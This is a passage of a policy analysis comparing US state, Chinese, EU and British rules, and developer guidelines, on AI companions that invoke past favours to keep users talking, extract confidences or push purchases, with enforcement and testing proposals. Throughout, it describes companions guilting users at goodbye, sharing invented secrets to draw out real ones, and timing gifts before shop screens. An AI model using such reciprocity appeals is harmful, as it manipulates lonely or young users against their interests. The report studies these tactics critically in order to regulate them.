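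The same draft has the broadest provision on guilt of the four. Colorado's statute requires reasonable measures to prevent responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". In judging those measures, the department would consider whether the operator had tested its safeguards against "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement". The user doesn't have to be leaving, so "after all I gave you, talk to me a bit longer" could count in the middle of a conversation. But this testing is only one factor the department would consider, so the draft doesn't ban the sentence itself. The factor also concerns only expressions that encourage continued engagement, which might not include a request for a coat.

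The department revised the draft on 6 October and kept 1 January 2027 as the starting date. In a cover letter, it said that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise doesn't bind the state and that the letter gives no examples of such violations. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. If the attorney general keeps the promise, an operator whose model occasionally mentions an old favour is unlikely to be an early target.

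According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law forbids companies to offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A Washington operator can defend itself by showing that it took sensible precautions, but Connecticut's test depends on what the companion could foreseeably do, which is a demanding standard for a language model that can write almost any sentence. Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is also broader than those of other states. The law's effect on reciprocity depends on whether a court would count a reminder of past favours as one of those interactions.

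California's first companion law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and doesn't restrict how companions keep users engaged. It requires companions to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. A second California law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a 16-year-old who died by suicide, was enacted on 10 September, according to CalMatters (2026). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* summarises its duties for companions available to children, which include documented risk assessments, age checks, limits on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change.

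The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, also defines a "child safety audit", in which an independent auditor examines an operator's internal controls and systems. Audits could matter more for reciprocity than another list of forbidden phrases, because an auditor might learn from a company's tests and records whether it designed a gift to set up a later sale.

Federal law could still override some of these state rules. Congress is considering several proposals on chatbots, and Gluck notes that state companion laws could face challenges over federal pre-emption or freedom of speech. If a court strikes down one provision, severability clauses in Washington's law and California's SB 243 preserve the rest, but Oregon's law has no such clause. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he asked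 for a federal law to pre-empt state rules, except child-safety protections. The provisions on guilt and gifts may be safer than other state AI rules, since most of them protect minors.

### China's rule on emotional manipulation

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid providers from emotionally manipulating users into making unreasonable decisions that harm them. This rule is broader than Washington's in that it protects adults and applies at any point in a conversation.

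The rule is also narrower because it applies only when the appeal leads to a decision that is both unreasonable and harmful. Someone who spends a month's rent on presents for a companion after repeated reminders of its kindness has probably made such a decision, but someone who buys a single cheap coat because of the same false debt probably hasn't. The rule therefore covers ruinous spending better than it covers many small requests for time.

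The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were more specific. They required emotional companionship services to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to. Such a rule would apply to the goodbye in case C without anyone having to prove that the user's decision to stay was unreasonable.

### The European Union's threshold of harm

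The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, for users of any age. The main ban, in Article 5, applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
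- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"I stayed up with you" is arguably deceptive, and some users would stay because of it. Significant harm is the difficult condition to meet, since losing twenty minutes doesn't qualify. Small harms might become significant if they accumulate. A user who spends €5 a day on presents loses €1,825 in a year, which is a serious loss for someone on a low income. A claimant would still have to show that the appeals caused the spending, not just that the user was fond of the character.

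In a 2026 study, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argue that Article 5 gives companion users too little protection. They accept that the article can cover psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. As they read the European Commission's guidelines, a companion crosses its threshold when it creates dependency or addiction that could lead users to hurt themselves or others. They object that this permits manipulation below that threshold.

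According to the study's legal analysis, Article 5 covers psychological harm but sets the threshold too high. The study's summary is less careful and says that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The analysis is more convincing, and under its reading a user who has become seriously dependent may have a claim.

Good intentions may not exempt operators from the ban. According to the study, "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind, and companies must have safeguards against a model drifting from that use. This is helpful when a model learns to mention past favours without being instructed to.

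A second part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. SciencesPo and BEUC point out that loneliness and grief fall outside these categories, although they are common reasons for wanting a companion. A recently widowed user who felt indebted to a companion for its comfort would therefore have to rely on the main ban.

### Unfair selling in Europe and Britain

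The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is older and doesn't require significant harm. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to make commercial decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. A companion's false claim to have made a sacrifice could be misleading if it led the user to buy a present. Pressure could be aggressive if the operator exploited a misfortune it knew about, such as a bereavement, to influence the purchase.

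The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, two of which resemble appeals to reciprocity. Traders may not demand payment for goods the consumer never asked for, and they may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. The necklace in case D narrowly avoids the first ban because the app invites the user to buy something else instead of charging for the necklace. A companion that begs for a subscription so that it can survive narrowly avoids the second because the livelihood at stake is the character's, not the trader's.

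SciencesPo and BEUC argue that the directive is out of date for digital services. Its usual test is a practice's effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and makes rational choices. Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment shows the weakness of this test, because participants understood that the gifts were meant to influence them and still repaid them. A stricter test can apply to groups that are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and under Commission guidance from 2021, vulnerability can depend on a person's situation. Lonely users therefore have a better argument under the directive than under the AI Act.

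The directive can cover manipulative design, contrary to the study's claim. The 2021 guidance applies it to dark patterns and counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a companion's appeal for more time could fall under it. Proving a violation is the harder problem, because consumers and regulators would have to show that the design was likely to change what people did, and operators hold most of the evidence.

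The researchers also tested three services. A tester posing as a man called Mark talked to Replika in half-hour sessions during December 2025 and January 2026. The app awarded points for every message and gave more for longer and bolder ones. It also showed more invitations to subscribe when the conversation became highly emotional or sexual, which supports one of the allegations in the earlier FTC complaint. Each persona used only one service, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the three.

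The character did not refer to these invitations in its own messages. This separation could make it harder to apply rules about what a companion says. In Washington, for instance, a subscription screen that appears just after a tender message may not look like the companion "soliciting" money, even though the operator arranged for the user to see both.

SciencesPo and BEUC want the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation, but the act isn't law yet.

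In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the operator of the companion app Replika, €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. Data protection law is also relevant to the invented secret in case B. If a company relies on consent to use people's data, they must give it freely, and consent for sensitive information generally must be explicit. SciencesPo and BEUC doubt that someone in distress or under manipulative pressure can give valid consent. Their argument is plausible, but the Italian case didn't test it.

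Britain has had principles for online games since 2014, when the Office of Fair Trading published them. They warn against pressuring children to buy things, for example by implying that a child will let a character down by not buying something. They also rule out direct appeals to children to make a purchase. If a companion told a child "I gave you a necklace, and you gave me nothing" and a shop then appeared, that would clearly be this kind of pressure to buy.

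The 2014 principles explained existing consumer law and did not create new offences. In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act replaced the main regulations they were based on and allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine companies directly. For adults, British law relies on general rules against misleading and aggressive selling, much as EU law does.

### What AI developers tell their models

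OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not steer users through psychological manipulation or treat revenue for the company as a goal in itself. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, including when someone sees it as a companion.

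The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more exact. Claude should appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or encourage reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. "I stayed up with you" would be inaccurate, and even a true statement such as "I helped you with that letter" would be irrelevant if Claude used it as a reason to keep talking.

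Neither document has a specific rule about calling in favours, but both are broad enough to cover most of the harmful cases, and both protect adults as well as children. Under the constitution, a company that builds a companion on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but may not instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

These documents describe what developers want, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI's passage on reliance should discourage pleas like the one Chen and Hiniker recorded from a ChatGPT companion, though that conversation may predate the passage. The documents also don't apply to companions built on other companies' models.

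### What companion operators promise

Companion operators' rules first restrict who may use the service by age. When SciencesPo and BEUC tested three services, Replika required users to be adults, Character.AI required them to be at least 16, and Snapchat's My AI at least 13. Character.AI and My AI turned away testers who gave too low an age but let them register with the same email address once they gave a higher one, whereas Replika blocked the address.

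An age limit protects children if it works, but it can also reduce an operator's other duties. Washington's rules on guilt and gifts apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor or directs its companion at minors. An adults-only service that removes every minor it discovers could still let its companion appeal to reciprocity with everyone else. Colorado's duty to estimate users' ages makes it harder for operators to avoid finding out which users are minors.

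Operators also publish rules on what users confide. In its regional privacy terms, Character.AI tells users, "please do not include any sensitive personal information in your interactions". Its privacy policy allows the company to train its models on the information it collects. SciencesPo and BEUC say the warning shifts the risk from the company to the user. It is also a strange instruction for a service where characters invite confidences, because a user who has just heard a character's secret is more likely to confide in return than to remember the privacy terms.

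## Which rule would stop the harmful cases and spare the harmless ones?

A ban on appealing to reciprocity to ask for money, personal information or more time would stop most of the harmful test cases and spare the harmless ones. It would need to protect adults as well as children, and its drafters would have to define when a gift and a sale count as linked. Notices look much less effective, because people often reciprocate a gift even when they know why it was given.

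Five possible rules cover most of the range:

1. Total ban: companions may not appeal to reciprocity at all.
2. Targeted ban: companions may not appeal to reciprocity to get money, personal information or more of the user's time.
3. Minors-only ban: the targeted ban, but only for users under 18.
4. Notice rule: companions may appeal to reciprocity if the app gives an AI notice or explains why it gave the gift.
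5. Opt-in rule: companions may appeal to reciprocity only in fiction or practice that the user has switched on.

Nobody seems to have proposed the total ban, which is mainly useful as an extreme for comparison. The targeted ban is also hypothetical, but parts of it resemble published proposals. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises designers not to let a chatbot mention its bond with a user while promoting a purchase, or give guilt-inducing replies when users try to leave. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) would prohibit undisclosed promotions in affectionate conversations and keep commercial and non-commercial conversation apart. None of these proposals deals specifically with past favours.

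The minors-only ban is closest to existing law, especially Washington's provision on gifts and spending. Advocacy groups have drafted related rules for other states. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would create safety duties for features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors, and a model law from Public Citizen would restrict reminders to come back for companionship.

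Joshi and colleagues also propose versions of the last two rules. They want chatbots to make clear when simulated emotion is fictional, and in their summary they recommend making it opt-in. In their detailed recommendations, they ask only for an easy way to opt out and a version without emotional features that is "possibly" the default. The requirement to explain a gift is hypothetical.

### The six cases under each rule

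The harmful cases are the goodbye (C), the invented secret (B) and, less seriously, the necklace (D).

| Case | Total ban | Targeted ban | Minors-only ban | Notice rule | Opt-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poem, nothing asked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: invented secret, then a request for a real one | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden for minors | Allowed with notice | Probably forbidden |
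| C: "stayed up with you" at goodbye | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden for minors | Allowed with notice | Forbidden |
| D: necklace, then a shop | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for minors | Allowed with notice | Unclear |
| E: social-skills practice | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with notice | Allowed |
| F: presents in a romance story | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with notice | Allowed |

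The necklace is the hardest case because nobody mentions giving anything back. The shop opens, and the operator can say the timing means nothing. Drafters could settle this with a fixed gap, for example by forbidding the app to show a shop or a price for ten minutes after the character gives a present, unless the user asks to see it. Ten minutes is arbitrary, but operators could easily follow the rule and regulators could easily check it. A gap also makes psychological sense because requests tend to work best soon after a benefit.

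In the case of the invented secret, the companion never says that the user owes it a secret, but it asks for one right after sharing its own, which most people would take as a suggestion that it is their turn. For the rule to cover this, "personal information" must include what users say in conversation as well as what they type into forms. The companion could still ask how the user is feeling, as long as it didn't present the answer as a fair exchange for what it had shared.

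The total ban probably forbids the social-skills remark, which implies that the user should return the companion's interest. It would also forbid a character in a romance from expecting a present in return, even if it exists only in the text. The targeted ban allows both, if "more time" means staying after the user wants to stop. Otherwise it would cover almost any request, since even a question about the user's day takes a minute to answer.

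The targeted ban and the opt-in rule give the same results in all six cases, but they differ in others. Outside a chosen fiction, the opt-in rule forbids a companion from saying "I told you a joke, so now it's your turn", although this does no harm. Within a chosen romance, it allows a character to say that her last present deserves a €20 coat from the real shop. The targeted ban correctly allows the joke request and forbids the coat request. Users could still have a switch for demanding characters, which would let a character ask them to stay, as long as it dropped the subject once they stepped out of the story. The switch shouldn't let the character ask for real money or real secrets.

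The minors-only ban has the widest political support. Even ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), which criticises state bills on companions, accepts that tokens and virtual rewards resembling gambling exploit children's inability to recognise manipulation. But adults can lose a lot of money too. Figueroa cites a BBC report about a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend. It isn't known whether the girlfriend appealed to reciprocity, but a minors-only ban wouldn't have applied if she had.

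A minors-only ban could also become redundant. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* describes a bill before Congress, the GUARD Act, that would bar minors from AI companions. If it passed and the age checks worked, the only remaining users would be adults, whom a minors-only ban doesn't protect.

### Would a notice be enough?

The notice rule allows every harmful case, so it is worth having only if notices weaken the appeals. Studies of people suggest that they may not. Malmendier and Schmidt found that people favoured givers whose ulterior motives they had recognised. Chao (2015), in a Caltech doctoral thesis, also concludes that people reciprocate the intent to give, regardless of any ulterior motive or how useful the gift is.

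Schmidt doesn't rely on openness himself. In an interview about his study with Malmendier, he said that he uses his website to ask students not to send him gifts, and that some fields should abolish gifts.

An AI notice instead tells users that the giver is a machine. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief based on the walk-through of five apps by Rauh and colleagues, reports that the apps relied on a single unchanging notice, shown when users created an account and at the bottom of the chat. The brief predicts that users will stop noticing it and suggests pop-ups after a certain time, or warnings when someone sends a great many messages. The lab has not tested either idea.

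There seems to be no published trial of whether AI notices in a companion app change how long users stay or how much they spend. Evidence on self-disclosure is mixed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a modest effect, which suggests that an honest label might make people slightly more guarded. But in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that many people confide in chatbots because they know a machine won't judge them or gossip. She and her co-author also warn that reminders can distress users who are sad that their companion isn't human. Theirs is an opinion article, but the argument about confiding is plausible, and if it is right, a notice could make the invented secret more effective.

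A notice can also come too early. Under Washington's law, an adult who chats for forty minutes each night might see the notice only at the start, then hear the companion bring up last night's kindness forty minutes later. An app could show the notice beside the appeal, for example by reminding the user that software doesn't sleep when the companion says "I stayed up with you." But if the reminder worked, the operator would have no reason to include the appeal, so operators would mostly use appeals that notices don't weaken.

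Explaining the gift is more promising in the necklace case. A label such as "free sample from our shop" would turn the character's present into an ordinary promotion. Some users would probably still buy something in return, but they would know who gave the gift and why.

### Too vague, or too easy to evade?

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (early 2026) that the bill did not define phrases such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise". It argued that courts would have to settle disputes about tone, context and intent, and that cautious companies would restrict harmless conversations to avoid being sued. The foundation wanted objective, testable requirements for product features instead.

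The foundation also proposed a defence for operators that gave AI notices, tried to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human and had a protocol for users at risk of suicide. But this defence would not have addressed the foundation's main complaint, which was about vague phrases, because it excluded violations of the sections on sexual content and manipulative techniques, where those phrases appear.

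In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, argued that the bill was too weak. He wanted its limits on manipulation to protect adults, including older people and people with cognitive disabilities. He also found a loophole in the definition of a companion. The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* covered a system only if it asked unprompted personal or emotional questions and met other conditions. Pincus pointed out that a chatbot could make leading statements instead, or say that it had a question but wasn't sure the user wanted to hear it, then ask once the user agreed.

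The final version closed that loophole by dropping the condition about questions. It still did not define "excessive praise", and its manipulation rules still covered only minors. The Washington State Legislature passed it 43 to 5 in the Senate and 74 to 21 in the House.

Pincus also suggested stopping chatbots from saying "I" or "me", which he called their most powerful manipulative technique. This rule would be easy to test, but it would change almost every message, including the harmless ones. It would also be easy to evade, since a chatbot could still say "last night's long talk deserves a little thank-you".

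Britain's 2014 principles for online games are drafted in a way that could answer both complaints. *The OFT's Principles for online and app-based games*, from the Office of Fair Trading, states each principle in general terms and then gives pairs of examples, one more likely to comply and one less likely. In one pair, a child looks after a hungry seagull. The game may invite the child to feed the seagull sardines, which are free and plentiful, or ice cream, which costs real money. It shouldn't say "Feed him ice cream or he will be unhappy" when the child has to buy more ice cream to prevent that.

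A rule for companions could work in the same way. It might say that neither a companion nor any screen shown with it may present a past benefit as a reason to pay, reveal personal information or stay longer. These invented examples could accompany it:

| More likely to comply | Less likely to comply |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight, and good luck with the interview." | "I helped you prepare all week, and you're leaving already?" |
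| A price list on a shop page that the user opened | "You're wearing my necklace. I'd love a coat." |
| "Do you want to talk about what happened?" | "You know my secret now, so what's yours?" |

The general sentence makes the rule harder to evade by rewording a question as a statement or moving the request to a payment screen. The examples show companies what to test for. The remaining disputes would be narrower than disputes about what counts as "excessive" praise.

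Even this rule would miss some manipulative selling. Joshi and colleagues report that when a user couldn't open one of Replika's blurred pictures, the companion replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The reply didn't mention a past favour, so the targeted ban probably wouldn't cover it, but their broader advice against using the relationship to sell upgrades would. Drafters who care mainly about the selling may prefer the broader version, though it would also catch tender remarks that create no sense of debt.

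Some designs can be identified without judging tone. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature lists "enabling or purporting to enable increased intimacy based on engagement or pay" as a companion feature. An inspector could check for this by looking at what each relationship level unlocks and how much engagement or payment it requires.

### Changing what companies train for

Rules about messages don't affect the reason a model learns to send them. Hiniker and colleagues offer five remedies for discussion, most of which concern how companies design and train their products:

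- Never design for attachment for its own sake. A therapy chatbot might need some rapport to work, but its designers should be able to name the user's goal that the attachment serves.
- Guide users back to relationships with other people, for example by helping them write a difficult message.
- Never optimise for measures of engagement or attachment.
- Test chatbots regularly for manipulative behaviour and unhealthy attachment, using what researchers know about human relationships.
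- Consider a "hive mind", in which a team of chatbots serves each user, so that no single character becomes the object of attachment.

The ban on optimising for engagement matters most for reciprocity, because it removes a reward that could teach a model to invoke reciprocity without being instructed to. But an operator could still train on a related measure, such as subscription renewals or users' ratings of how loved they felt. The ban also would not cover appeals to reciprocity that an employee wrote by hand. It would therefore work better alongside the targeted ban than in place of it.

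The hive mind would weaken appeals to reciprocity because debts depend on a shared history, and one chatbot can't easily call in a favour that a different one did. But many users value continuity and were upset when a model update changed their companion. A hive mind would also spoil a long romance story like case F, so it seems too disruptive to adopt for this problem alone.

### How could a regulator check?

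Testers could hold scripted conversations in which they accept the companion's gifts, confide in it and then say goodbye. These need to run over many sessions, both to give the companion past favours to bring up and because users' reactions change over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) explain that the intensity of a stimulus shapes how appealing it is at first, but repeated exposure changes how much people like and want it.

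A chatbot's replies vary, so one bad message proves little about how often it sends them, and a few good ones don't prove that it is safe. Suppose a companion asks the user to repay a favour in 2% of goodbyes. The chance that testers see no such requests in 50 independent goodbyes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They would need about 150 goodbyes to reduce that to 5%. A language model could make this affordable by playing the user, as GPT-4o did in the study of farewells.

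Regulators could also count the appeals in a sample of real messages, with users' names removed. A program would have to do most of the reading, and it would raise many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 100,000 messages link a past gift to a request for money, information or time, and that the program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Operator that breaks the rule | Operator that follows it |
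|---|---|---|
| Messages that break the rule | 200 | 0 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 0 |
| False alarms | 998 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,178 | 1,000 |

Only 15% of the first operator's flagged messages break the rule, and the second operator has almost as many flags despite doing nothing wrong. A regulator that fined companies for flags alone would punish both, so people would have to read the flagged messages, which would take about 39 hours at two minutes each. Even then, reviewers would disagree about some of them, as the researchers who marked the companion apps did. Improving the program would save much of this work. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, about 64% of the first operator's flags would be correct.

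An operator could test whether a gift increases spending by randomly choosing which users receive one. Suppose 10,000 users see the shop after the companion gives them a necklace, and 300 of them buy something. Another 10,000 see the same shop without a gift, and 240 buy something. If the gift had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred such tests. With only 1,000 users in each group and the same purchase rates, the gap could easily be chance, so small outside studies would probably miss the effect.

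The comparison wouldn't show why people spent more, since the necklace might have reminded them that the shop sold jewellery. A third group could receive the same necklace as a labelled promotion from the app. If that group bought just as much, the character's apparent affection probably made little difference. Regulators might not need to order new experiments on users, because they could ask for the results of tests operators had already run.

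Design documents could show whether a company meant a gift to lead to a sale. The AI Accountability Lab argues that choosing a design already known to be manipulative is enough to indicate intent. This goes too far, since a designer may copy daily rewards from another app without thinking about debt. A plan to show the shop "while the user feels grateful" would be much better evidence, as would a test in which managers kept the version that sold more. But a model can learn by itself to press users to return favours, even if the company's documents show no such intent, so inspectors would also need to read the model's messages.

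Long-term users could help with that, because they have months of shared history that testers find hard to imitate. Joshi and colleagues recommend an in-app button for reporting problems such as guilt-inducing language or repeated resistance to goodbyes. Reports would come mostly from users annoyed enough to complain, so they would be a poor measure of how common appeals are, but they would give testers real examples to build their scripts around.
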